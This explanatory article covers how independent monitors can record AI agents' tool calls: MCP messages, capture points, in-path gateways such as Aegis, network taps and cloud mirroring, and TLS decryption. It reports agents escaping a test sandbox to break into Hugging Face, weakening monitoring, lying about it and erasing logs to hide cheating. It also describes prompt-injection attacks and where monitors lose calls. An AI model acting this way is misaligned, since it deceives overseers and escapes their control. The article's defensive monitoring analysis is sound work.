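# Recording an AI agent's tool calls from outside the data path

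## What is a tool call, and at which points can it be recorded?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can read files, run commands and send requests to other services. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request, which software outside the model carries out, returning the result as more text. This repeats until the agent finishes its task or stops without finishing it. A *tool call* is a request together with its result. An agent's actions start as tool calls, so anyone who has to investigate an incident or answer for an agent's behaviour will want a record of them.

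Many agents keep some log of their own tool calls. A *monitor* is a system or organisation that keeps an independent record and that the agent cannot control. It can copy the calls as they happen without being placed between the agent and its tools. The quality of this record depends on what a call looks like on its way from the model to the tool, and on where the monitor copies it.

### The agent loop

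The program that runs an agent is its *harness*, and the person or organisation that runs the harness is the *operator*. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt, which contains instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.
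2. The model replies with a final message or with a request for a tool call.
3. The harness parses the request and carries it out. It may do the work itself, start another process on the same machine, or send a message to a remote server.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool.

A single reply can hold several calls, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume it does. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds variations of the same pattern in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and other agents.

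Step 3 has one exception. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the harness may trigger several searches before any reply comes back, and the harness usually receives information about them only in the finished reply. The operator's machine never executes those calls, so a recorder that monitors it for new processes or connections to websites will not detect them.

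### One call as data

Suppose a coding agent opens a ticket in an issue tracker. In OpenAI's format, the model's request and the result that the harness returns look roughly like this:

```json
{ "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_c3",
  "name": "mcp__tracker__create_ticket",
  "arguments": "{\"title\": \"Login test fails\"}" }

{ "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_c3",
  "output": "Created ticket T-481" }
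```

The `call_id` links the result to the request. Nothing has reached the tracker at this stage. The arguments are a string that the model generated, and the harness still has to parse it and determine what to do.

To reach the tracker, the harness uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format through which agents reach tool servers. It translates the request into a message in JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a procedure on another machine, and the server replies in kind:

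```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_ticket",
    "arguments": { "title": "Login test fails" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "coding-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
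  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Created ticket T-481" } ],
    "isError": false } }
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the three `_meta` fields on every request. It also separates two kinds of failure. If the tool hits an error, such as an invalid date, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true. If the request is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns a JSON-RPC error instead of a result. A recorder that checks only `isError` will miss these JSON-RPC errors.

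These two pairs of messages describe the same call but share no identifier. The harness is not required to copy `call_c3` into the MCP message, and the number 7 has no meaning in the model's messages. A monitor with copies of both pairs has to match them by tool name, arguments and time, unless the harness adds a common trace identifier. That identifier now has an agreed place in `_meta`, where the notes on the 2026 release candidate fix the names of the trace fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One trace can then follow a call from the harness through the MCP server to whatever that server contacts next. These fields are not among the three that every request must carry.

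One tool call can also produce more than one MCP request. An MCP server may reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client must then resend the request with the answer attached and a new `id`. A monitor that counts MCP requests would therefore count this single call twice.

### Three calls and one download

The ticket is the end of a small job, which will serve as the running example. A coding agent is looking into a failing test. It

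1. reads a configuration file, `settings.toml`, which the harness opens directly;
2. runs a test script, `run_tests.sh`, which itself downloads a package from a public registry before the tests start;
3. creates a ticket through an MCP server that another company runs, over an encrypted connection.

The model made three tool calls. The download was an effect of one of them, not a separate call, and no trace of it reaches the model unless the script prints a line about the package. A complete log of calls therefore has three entries. A log of effects has entries for the opened file, the shell and each process it started, the connection to the registry, the package on the disk, and so on.

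Logs of effects get long quickly. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to record agents from the operating system, and tried it on an agent they had told to clone and build a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events for this attack and then merged them into 37.

A log of calls is much shorter, but it can look harmless when the calls' effects are not. The same authors point out that an application-level monitor might record only a successful call to execute a script, while a system-level monitor records a shell process writing to a file. The log can look harmless even when each harmful step is a separate call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads a poisoned GitHub issue, sends the developer's cloud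 credentials to a stranger and deletes the repository's history. The log would show only ordinary tool calls made under the developer's own permissions.

Recording effects has a disadvantage, because the entry for an effect, such as a connection to the registry, does not show which call led to it. AgentSight infers the link from process ancestry, timing and matching text, and this inference can be wrong, particularly when several agents share a machine.

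### The five capture points

A *capture point* is the place where the monitor takes its copy. There are five:

| Capture point | File read | Test run | Package download | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface: the exchange between harness and model | Call and result | Call and result | Only what the script printed | Call and result |
| Harness | Call and result | Call and result | Only what the script printed | Call, result and MCP messages |
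| Host: the operating system under the harness | The opened file and the process that opened it | The shell and its child processes | The connection and the files written | The connection; its contents only if the recorder reads them outside the encryption |
| Network | No separate traffic | No separate traffic | A connection to the registry | An encrypted connection to the MCP server |
| Receiving service | Nothing | Nothing | The registry's entry for the request | The full request and result |

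The contents of `settings.toml` do cross the network, because the harness sends them to the model in the next prompt. The connection to the model provider is encrypted, so a recorder on the network captures them but can't read them. The network entry for the ticket assumes a remote MCP server. If the server ran on the agent's own machine and exchanged messages with the harness over standard input and output, the call itself would produce no network traffic, though the server might still contact the tracker.

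All three calls appear at the model interface in a tidy format, but a monitor there can record only the request and the result that the harness reports. The user may have refused the call, or the harness may have failed to run it, and the harness's report is the monitor's only evidence of what happened.

Bolin notes that Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the same call appears in many requests and the recorder has to discard the repeats by `call_id`. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted list, so a recorder that started late might not be able to recover the early calls from the history.

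### In the path and out of the path

A component is *in the path* if a call must pass through it to take effect, as with a proxy or gateway. It is *out of the path* if it receives a copy of the call, and the call takes effect whether or not the copy arrives. Switching the recorder off shows which kind it is, because the agent's calls will fail if it was in the path.

Obot's *What to Log When an Agent Calls a Tool* recommends recording in the path, at a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers, because the gateway already handles every call and has the user's identity. Obot sells such a gateway, which is a reason for caution, but the argument is reasonable for calls that do go through one. In the example, only the ticket call does. The harness reads the file and runs the script on its own machine, so those two calls don't pass through the gateway.

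AgentSight operates outside the data path. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, to copy events while the agent keeps working.

Whether a recorder is in the data path is a separate choice from where it captures the call. On the network, a proxy is in the path, while a recorder that receives packets duplicated to a second port by a switch is outside it. Inside the harness, a logging step that must succeed before the tool runs is in the path. If the harness sends the copy in the background and ignores failures, the recorder is outside the path, even though the code that makes the copy is next to the code that makes the call.

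### Four properties of a record

*Completeness* means that every call made within a stated scope has a record. The scope must be specific enough for someone to check the claim, such as "every call that the tracker's MCP server received from this account" rather than "everything the agent did". A monitor at the MCP server can have a record that is complete within its scope but contains nothing about the configuration file or the tests.

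*Integrity* means that the record matches what passed the capture point and stays that way. A record can be wrong from the start, if the recorder cuts off a long result or accepts a forged message, or become wrong months later, if someone edits the store.

*Timeliness* is how soon after the call the monitor can read the record. The acceptable delay depends on the use. A day may be fine for an audit but is too long for someone who wants to stop the agent before it creates the ticket.

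*Independence* means that neither the agent nor the operator can suppress, alter or invent records. A record can be independent of the agent but not of the operator. If the harness writes its log to a file that the agent's shell has no permission to access, the agent cannot change the log, but the operator can still edit it in a text editor. The MCP server in the example belongs to another company, so neither the agent nor the operator can tamper with its record unless they have some other way into that company's systems.

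No capture point does well on all four criteria. The harness holds all three calls in readable form, but the operator controls it entirely. The MCP server is the most independent of the five capture points, but only one of the three calls can be recorded there.

### The fields of a record

A record of the ticket call, copied at the harness, might look like this:

```json
{ "call_id": "call_c3",
  "session": "run-0142",
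  "agent": { "client": "coding-agent 1.0", "account": "ci-bot" },
  "tool": "create_ticket",
  "arguments": { "title": "Login test fails" },
  "result": { "status": "ok", "text": "Created ticket T-481" },
  "time": { "request": "2026-10-07T09:12:32.118Z",
            "result": "2026-10-07T09:12:32.530Z" },
  "capture_point": "harness" }
```

A record of a tool call contains a call identifier, a session, the agent's identity, the tool's name and arguments, the result, the time, and the point at which the call was captured. Several of these fields are harder to fill in than they look.

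The session groups the calls that belong to one run of the agent. Under the previous version of MCP, a server reached over HTTP could issue a session identifier, which the client repeated on each later request, and a monitor could group calls by it. The version of 28 July 2026 removed that identifier and the opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each message now carries its own protocol version and client name, so a monitor can interpret a single copied message without the start of the conversation. But MCP doesn't require the message to include anything that connects it to the agent's other calls, so a monitor has to get the session from the harness or from a trace identifier.

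Identity has a similar weakness, because the client fills in `clientInfo` itself and every copy of the same harness may fill it in identically. Obot proposes separate entries for the user, the client program, the model and the credentials behind the call. The credentials are probably the most useful of these to an outsider, because a service that requires a login has to check them before it acts.

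For results, Obot advises against keeping the full text by default, because results are large and often contain data the operator wants to protect. It suggests recording the status, size and duration, plus a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. This is sensible for routine operations but would make an investigation harder. In the two attacks described above, the agent read the hostile instruction on a web page in one case and in a GitHub issue in the other. A record without results would show what the agent did next but not what caused it. A hash can confirm that a text found elsewhere is the one the tool returned, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

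A record of a tool call needs two timestamps, one for the request and one for the result, because the gap between them may be long. For example, under an MCP extension called Tasks, a server can answer a call with a handle and let the client collect the result later.

There is no settled format for recording tool calls yet. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and traces, lists `execute_tool` as an operation in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, but still marks it as under development.

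Obot's schema has no field for the capture point, and it doesn't need one because a single gateway writes every record. The field becomes necessary when copies come from several capture points, because a missing result can mean different things depending on where the call was recorded. If a network record of the ticket has no result, the recorder probably could not decrypt the connection. If a harness record has no result, the call may have failed or may still be running.

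## Why keep the record outside the agent's reach and outside the data path?

Setting up a monitor involves two separate decisions: who keeps the record, and whether the recorder is in the path of the calls. A recorder outside the path may still keep its log where the operator can edit it, and a gateway in the path may belong to a company that lets neither the agent nor the operator edit its log.

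### Who keeps the record

When the agent's own process writes the log, the record comes from the party being monitored. It may well be accurate, and it is usually good enough for a developer looking for a bug. But someone who has only this log cannot tell whether a call is missing from it, and asking the agent may not help. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during ordinary coding tasks and that one had then wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

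A single call can also destroy the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to write a database command that deletes the audit log table. If that table held the only record of the agent's calls, this call would erase its own entry. A copy stored where the agent has no permissions would survive.

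### The Hugging Face intrusion as a problem of evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, running as agents, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the solutions to the test. Hugging Face had no access to the harness that ran the agents, so it had to work out what they did from the traces they left.

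Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs, rather than from its own logs. The sandbox belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, and the agents had taken it over and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while it was stopping the intrusion, translated them into shell commands and matched them to its own platform logs. It names no OpenAI logs among its sources for the count.

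The agents could run commands on the sandbox as root (with full control), so they could probably have deleted those logs. The logs survived in large part by luck. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a page that replays the attack, gives a total of 17,613, but this is a minimum because the company retrieved only some of the logs.

Other parties held different traces of the same events:

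| Where the traces were | What they contained | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A third party's code sandbox | The agents' commands and test submissions | Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs |
| Hugging Face's own systems | Activity on its API and dataset-processing machines | Nothing from inside OpenAI; investigators deciphered most of the encrypted payloads, not all |
| OpenAI's systems | Test runs, the models' written reasoning, use of internal services | Incomplete view of Hugging Face's systems; the operator keeps the records |
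| Two public repositories on Hugging Face | The agents' tools, command output and stolen files | Uploads from less than nine hours; 510 of 544 objects retrieved |

The last row comes from SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, in which a security vendor describes what it collected from repositories the agents had used for storage. The vendor needed no help from either company because the repositories were public at the time. But the repositories covered a small part of a campaign of about 108 hours, and the vendor could not determine why the agents had made one change to a container image.

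Hugging Face's own logs had a different weakness. The agents had encoded much of what they sent, so nobody could read it directly in the logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' key. A record can therefore have an entry for every message and still reveal little until someone decodes it.

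#### What the operator's records added

Hugging Face describes its attacker as "the agent". In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, using two different models and exchanging messages through an internal package server. Requests from several agents can look like one actor's work if they all arrive through the same base. OpenAI could also trace the agents' misuse of the package server back to April and read the models' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their motive from what they searched for and took.

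Connecting the two sides of the incident required both companies' records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. These matches were convincing because each company had found its evidence before the two compared findings.

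The accounts still differ in places. According to noze's timeline summary, the agents were running commands as root on the sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events gives 11:34 UTC as the first confirmed root access on what appears to be the same machine. The times probably differ because each company lists the earliest event in its own evidence. A reader with only one account would have no reason to suspect this discrepancy of seven and a half hours.

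OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. We would expect this if those logs were outside the agents' reach, but the finding covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed, and OpenAI is reporting on its own systems.

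For that reason, it matters that outsiders also looked at the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the models' behaviour. They worked on site without pay, according to breached.company, which counts their report among four independent accounts of the intrusion. METR and Redwood could form their own judgement, but the run records they examined were presumably OpenAI's. An outside examiner can catch a misreading of a log, and perhaps an inconsistency in it, but cannot restore a call that the operator never recorded.

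An agent may also be able to reach a log that another company owns. The agents obtained root access on at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, and could then have altered any log stored only there. A record is safe from this only if a copy leaves the machine before the agent takes control of it.

### A monitor in the path: Aegis

A monitor in the data path can act before a tool call takes effect. In October 2026, three US agencies advised operators to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

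Aegis, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, shows how such a monitor can work. It adds a small library to the program that runs the agent. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library holds the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server, the gateway. The gateway works in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text inside nested structures up to 32 levels deep. It stops at 10,000 pieces, so that a huge call cannot overwhelm it.
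2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as injected shell commands and the names of sensitive files. What the arguments contain counts for more than what the tool is called, so giving a dangerous tool a harmless name does not help an attacker much.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies and decides to allow it, block it or hold it for a person.

If the gateway holds a call, the agent stops completely. The library checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. Aegis records each decision in a signed log.

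Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common trick for getting past a database's checks. The team chose the attacks from techniques that others had already documented, so the perfect score shows only that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they describe. The team warns that the system may miss new variants.

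In the running example, Aegis would examine all three of the coding agent's calls because it catches them in the model's reply, but it would miss the package download inside `run_tests.sh`.

### What a place in the path costs

Aegis's automatic checks add very little delay, although delay is the obvious objection to standing in the data path. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. (A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values.) A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to write a reply. At the median delay, checking all 17,613 recovered actions of the July intrusion would have added less than two and a half minutes to four and a half days. The team ran the gateway locally, so a remote one would add network time. The wait for a human reviewer is much longer, and if an operator sends many calls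 to review, the agent will spend most of its time suspended.

The other objections are more serious, and the July intrusion illustrates them, although the component involved was not a monitor. OpenAI's test environments were supposed to install software through an internal Artifactory package server instead of contacting public registries directly. That put the server in the path of the agents' package downloads.

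The server was a single point of failure, and heavy traffic from the agents made it unavailable late on 4 July. A gateway that handles every tool call can fail in the same way and stop every agent that depends on it. An agent can cause this unintentionally by sending too much traffic.

*The server held keys that an intruder could use.* The agents exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, and later obtained a key that let them issue themselves administrator credentials. A gateway that reads encrypted calls has to hold the keys to decrypt them, and it may also hold the credentials it uses to make calls for the agent. An intruder who takes it over can read the traffic and perhaps act in the agent's name. Signing keys need the same care. Aegis signs log entries with a separate key for each agent, and anyone who obtained one could sign a false entry.

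A component in the data path, such as a gateway, can also miss calls that go around it. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the program it has modified, such as a script's direct request to a service. An operator can reduce this problem by closing every other route, but that takes a lot of work. OpenAI's plans after the incident include restricting indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

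### What copying costs

A recorder out of the path avoids several of these problems. It adds little or no delay to each call, and the agent's work doesn't depend on it. It can analyse one call for an hour while the agent makes a hundred more. It needs no credentials for the agent's tools, because it never makes a call itself. Custody of keys can still be a problem, because the recorder needs some way to decrypt any encrypted traffic it has to read. The recorder also has to interpret data that the agent has influenced, so a malicious message could exploit a flaw in it. That would be harder for the agent if it received no reply and didn't know the recorder existed.

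The drawback is that the monitor cannot stop the call it is checking. By the time it reads the copy of the ticket request, the ticket may already exist. This hardly matters for a ticket, because somebody can close it. But if the agent sends a password to a stranger, the owner can replace the password but cannot undo what happened before it was replaced.

A copy of a call can still help someone stop the next one if it arrives soon enough. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from the busiest day of the July intrusion, an average of more than five a minute. If each action was one call, a monitor reading the copies a minute late would have been about five calls behind on average, even if it recognised every harmful call immediately.

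The second drawback is that the agent can keep working unrecorded when the recorder breaks. The coding agent can read `settings.toml`, run the tests and create the ticket while the recorder is down, and its work will look no different. Unless another capture point has a copy, the monitor will never receive a record of those three calls.

### Failing open and failing closed

A component in the path *fails open* if calls go ahead when it breaks or cannot reach a decision. It *fails closed* if they stop. A recorder out of the path leaves the calls running in any case:

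| Arrangement | While the monitor works | When the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the path, failing closed | It can record and block calls | Calls on that path stop |
| In the path, failing open | It can record and block calls | Calls go ahead with no check and possibly no record |
| Out of the path | It can record calls but not block them | Calls go ahead with no record |

A gateway that fails open can therefore leave the same gap as a copying recorder. Its advantage exists only while it is working.

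Failing closed is the safe choice for some calls. Aegis does this when it cannot read a call's arguments to the end. In one test, the team hid an attack 50 levels deep, past the gateway's limit of 32, and the gateway treated the call as suspicious. If it had failed open, an attacker could have hidden a command by burying it deep enough. The same reasoning applies to overload. If a gateway fails open when it is overloaded, an agent that can flood it can keep calls off the record.

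But failing closed means that every fault in the monitor also interrupts the service. An operator whose agents stop several times a week will be tempted to build a bypass around the gateway, and that bypass may stay open after the fault is fixed. The gateway also becomes an easy target for an attacker who wants to disrupt the operator's work. A sensible compromise is to decide whether to fail open or closed based on the consequences of each call. While the gateway is down, the coding agent could still read configuration files but not send data to another company.

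An operator can also fail closed without putting the recorder in the data path, by stopping the whole run when something is wrong with the monitoring. This is slower and less precise than blocking one call. OpenAI has adopted a version of this for alerts. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for each category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports.

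Some designs place a check inside the data path and monitors outside it, because a check that can stop a call is easier to tolerate when it applies to few calls, and a record is more useful the more it covers. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-Review has a second model examine calls that need elevated permissions before they run. It can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. Other monitors examine the agents' reasoning and tool actions, and OpenAI wants them to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The goal is for these monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is found, so the agent may have made many more calls before staff are alerted. In preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

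A copy taken elsewhere also gives the monitor something to compare with the gateway's log. If the copy contains a call that the gateway should have handled but did not record, the call bypassed the gateway or the gateway's log is wrong. This works only if the two recorders can fail separately. If they run on the same machine, or if one administrator's password opens both, a single intruder can remove the call from both records.

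## How can tool calls be copied from network traffic?

A recorder on the network runs on equipment where the agent normally has no account. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Risk and Compliance Management* that capable attackers often start by disabling or evading the security tools on the machine they have entered. A recorder elsewhere on the network can keep copying after that. But a network carries packets, small pieces of data labelled with the addresses of their sender and receiver, so the recorder has to get a copy of the packets, decrypt them and turn them back into tool calls.

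### Optical splitters

In a fibre-optic cable, packets travel as pulses of light. A *passive optical splitter* sends part of the light on to its destination and the rest to a recorder. The splitter has no power supply or software, so it cannot crash, and the live traffic continues if the recorder is off. An even split halves the light in each branch, a loss of 3 decibels, so both receivers must be sensitive enough to read the weaker signal.

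The two directions of a link normally use separate fibres, and the recorder gets a copy of each. Every packet on the fibres reaches the recorder's inputs, including damaged packets that a switch would discard, but the recorder will lose any it cannot store or process. If a 10 Gbit/s link is 70% full in each direction, the recorder has to take in 14 Gbit/s, or about 6.3 terabytes an hour.

Installing a splitter requires briefly disconnecting the cable. On copper cables at 1 Gbit/s and above, passive splitting does not work because both directions share the same wires, so a powered device has to separate the signals and send them on. The link can go down if that device fails. Any device that copies traffic from a cable, powered or not, is called a *tap*.

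### Mirror ports

A *mirror port* is a port on a network switch that receives copies of the packets passing through the switch's other ports. Setting one up usually takes only a configuration change, so it is cheaper than a tap. Port mirroring is sometimes called a tap. NIST's *Build Implementation*, for example, uses "network tap" for the port-mirroring function of a virtual switch in its lab systems.

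The weakness of a mirror port is its capacity. A link carries traffic in both directions at once, but the copies of both directions have to leave through a single port in one direction. Take the same 10 Gbit/s link, 70% full each way, and a mirror port that also runs at 10 Gbit/s:

- The switch has 7 + 7 = 14 Gbit/s of copies to send through a port that can carry 10 Gbit/s.
- The excess is 4 Gbit/s. A 12 MB buffer holds 96 megabits, so it fills in 96 Mbit ÷ 4 Gbit/s = 24 milliseconds.
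- After that, the switch discards 4 of every 14 gigabits, or about 29% of the copies.

The live traffic is unaffected, so nobody using the network will notice the problem. A usage graph that averages over five minutes would not show a brief overload either. At an average of 40% each way, the copies add up to 8 Gbit/s and fit through the port, but if both directions briefly run at full speed, the excess is 10 Gbit/s and the same buffer fills in less than 10 milliseconds.

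Sending each direction to its own mirror port solves the capacity problem in this example, because 7 Gbit/s fits through a 10 Gbit/s port. But anyone who can change the switch's settings can still turn the copying off, so the record is independent of the operator only if somebody else administers the switch.

### Traffic mirroring in a cloud

Many agents run on rented virtual machines, where the customer has no access to the network cables. Some cloud providers can copy the packets in software instead. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a mirroring session has a source (the virtual machine's network interface), a filter that selects packets, and a target that receives the copies. The virtual machine needs no extra software, so an agent that takes control of it has no recording program to stop.

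Mirrored traffic counts toward the machine's network limits. According to AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations*, a machine that receives 1 Gbit/s and sends 1 Gbit/s has to handle 4 Gbit/s once both directions are mirrored. If the total exceeds the machine's limit on bandwidth or on packets per second, AWS drops the mirrored packets first to protect the production traffic. If the packets are small, the machine can reach its packet limit and lose copies well below its bandwidth limit.

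So AWS doesn't guarantee that a copy will arrive, and an AWS help article adds that very short bursts of traffic can also cause losses. A customer described a test in a post on the company's question forum, *traffic mirroring seeing significant networkpacketsskipmirrorin and networkpacketsskipmirrorout counts in cloudwatch*. All the live packets arrived, but 0.4% of the copies were missing at 750 Mbit/s and 12.85% at 1,500 Mbit/s. This is one unverified test of a single stream of data, so the percentages may not apply to other machines.

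#### Packets that arrive cut short

The provider wraps each copy in extra headers for delivery, making it longer than the original packet. If the copy exceeds the target's maximum packet size (MTU), its end can be cut off. Alibaba Cloud's *Traffic mirror* gives the example of a 1,500-byte packet copied to a target that accepts 1,500 bytes. The copy doesn't fit because the added header takes up 50 bytes.

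AWS gives a similar example with larger packets. When an 8,996-byte packet is copied to a target that accepts at most 9,001 bytes, the headers add 54 bytes and the copy loses its last 49. AWS recommends lowering the maximum packet size on the source machine to 8,947 bytes. An outside monitor would need the operator's help with this, because the setting is on the agent's machine.

Encryption makes the loss of 49 bytes out of 8,996 more serious. The sender encrypts data in records of up to about 16 kilobytes, each with a check value that covers the whole record. If any byte is missing, the monitor cannot verify the record, although it might still decipher some of the text. Truncation repeatedly damages long results because they fill packets to the limit, while short requests fit in small packets and get through intact.

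#### Traffic the mirror leaves out

AWS does not mirror some kinds of traffic, including traffic to the instance metadata service, from which a virtual machine can obtain temporary credentials for other cloud services. If an agent took credentials from there, the mirror would contain their later use over the network but not the request for them. According to TechTarget, mirroring also leaves out packets that security rules drop at the source, so a blocked attempt may not appear in the copies.

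A second recorder can also cause gaps. AWS mirrors each packet only once, to the highest-priority session whose filter matches it. AWS's *Understand traffic mirror session concepts* describes using these priorities to send web traffic to one appliance and everything else to another. An operator could also create a higher-priority session for its own use, and the external monitor would stop receiving any packets that session matched, even though the monitor's own session was still active.

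Deleting the source's network interface also deletes the session. An agent with permission to replace the interface could therefore end the copying, perhaps without intending to. The monitor is better protected if the session belongs to an account that neither the agent nor the operator can use. When several accounts share a network, AWS prevents the other accounts from viewing or changing the network owner's sessions.

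The receiving end can also fail, for example when the recorder is behind a load balancer, which distributes traffic among several machines. AWS's *Understand traffic mirror target concepts* warns that mirroring keeps sending copies to a load balancer node even after the load balancer has removed that node from its address list.

### Why small losses matter

Losing one packet in a thousand can leave a much larger share of tool calls incomplete, because a call and its result often take up many packets and the monitor needs all of them. Suppose a call is spread over 20 packets, enough for roughly 29 kilobytes of text, and each packet's copy has an independent 0.1% chance of being lost. The probability of capturing the whole call is $0.999^{20}$, or about 98%, so about one call in 50 is incomplete. If each of the 17,613 recovered actions in the July intrusion had been a call of this size, about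 350 of them would have had gaps.

The same calculation for the customer's test and for the overloaded mirror port gives:

| Source of the loss figure | Copies lost | Chance that a 20-packet call survives intact |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative small loss | 0.1% | 98% |
| Customer's test, 750 Mbit/s | 0.4% | 92% |
| Customer's test, 1,000 Mbit/s | 1.74% | 70% |
| Customer's test, 1,250 Mbit/s | 6.4% | 27% |
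| Customer's test, 1,500 Mbit/s | 12.85% | 6% |
| Mirror port with a full buffer | 29% | 0.1% |

In practice, packets tend to be lost in bursts while a buffer is full, rather than independently. For the same overall loss rate, bursts damage fewer calls but damage each one more. Copies are also most likely to be lost when traffic is heaviest, so an agent that uploads a large archive of stolen files could cause the congestion that removes the upload from the record.

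The network doesn't fill these gaps in the copy. TCP, the protocol that delivers most such traffic, makes the sender resend a packet if the receiver didn't get it. When only the copy is lost, the receiver has the original packet, so the sender doesn't resend it.

### From packets to a tool call

Suppose the monitor has copied the connection on which the coding agent creates its ticket. Five steps turn the packets into a record:

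1. *Capture.* The recorder notes when each packet arrived and stores it. If the packet came from a cloud mirror, the recorder also removes the headers that the provider added.
2. *Reassembly.* Packets can arrive out of order or more than once. The recorder groups them into connections by their addresses and port numbers. TCP numbers the bytes in each direction, so the recorder can sort the packets, discard duplicates and find gaps.
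3. *Decryption.* The monitor decrypts the two directions separately, using keys for that connection.
4. *Parsing.* The decrypted bytes are normally HTTP, the protocol of the web. The monitor separates the HTTP messages, decompresses them if necessary, and looks for the JSON-RPC message inside. A reply may also arrive as a stream of fragments that the monitor has to join.
5. *Pairing.* The monitor matches the result to its request by the JSON-RPC `id`, which was 7 in the ticket example. Another client can use the same number at the same time, so the monitor also has to check that both messages belong to the same exchange.

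QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, encrypts the information needed to put the data in order, so the monitor has to decrypt the packets before it can reassemble the stream.

A mistake in an early step affects everything after it. For example, a passive observer may rebuild a stream differently from the endpoint that accepted it. The effect of a lost packet depends on where it falls. If it falls in the middle of a long result, the monitor may lose a few kilobytes of text. But if it contained the start of an encrypted connection, the monitor may be unable to match the connection to its key, and would then lose every call on that connection.

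### Why the server's long-term key is not enough

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the running example, it would protect the connections to the model provider, the package registry and the ticket server. A TLS connection starts with a *handshake*, in which the client and the server agree on fresh session keys. The server also proves its identity with a long-term private key.

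Under older versions of TLS, this long-term key could be enough to decrypt recorded traffic. In RSA key exchange, the client chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it over the network. A monitor with the matching private key could decrypt the secret and work out the session keys, even months later. NIST notes that many companies inspected their internal traffic this way, and that their passive decryption worked only with RSA key exchange.

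TLS 1.3 removed that option, as Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, explains in the current text of the standard. Its usual replacement is an ephemeral Diffie–Hellman exchange. In simplified form, with a public number $g$ and arithmetic in a suitable mathematical group:

1. The client picks a random secret $a$ and sends $g^a$.
2. The server picks a random secret $b$ and sends $g^b$. It signs the handshake with its long-term key.
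3. The client computes $(g^b)^a$ and the server computes $(g^a)^b$. Both get $g^{ab}$, from which they derive the session keys.

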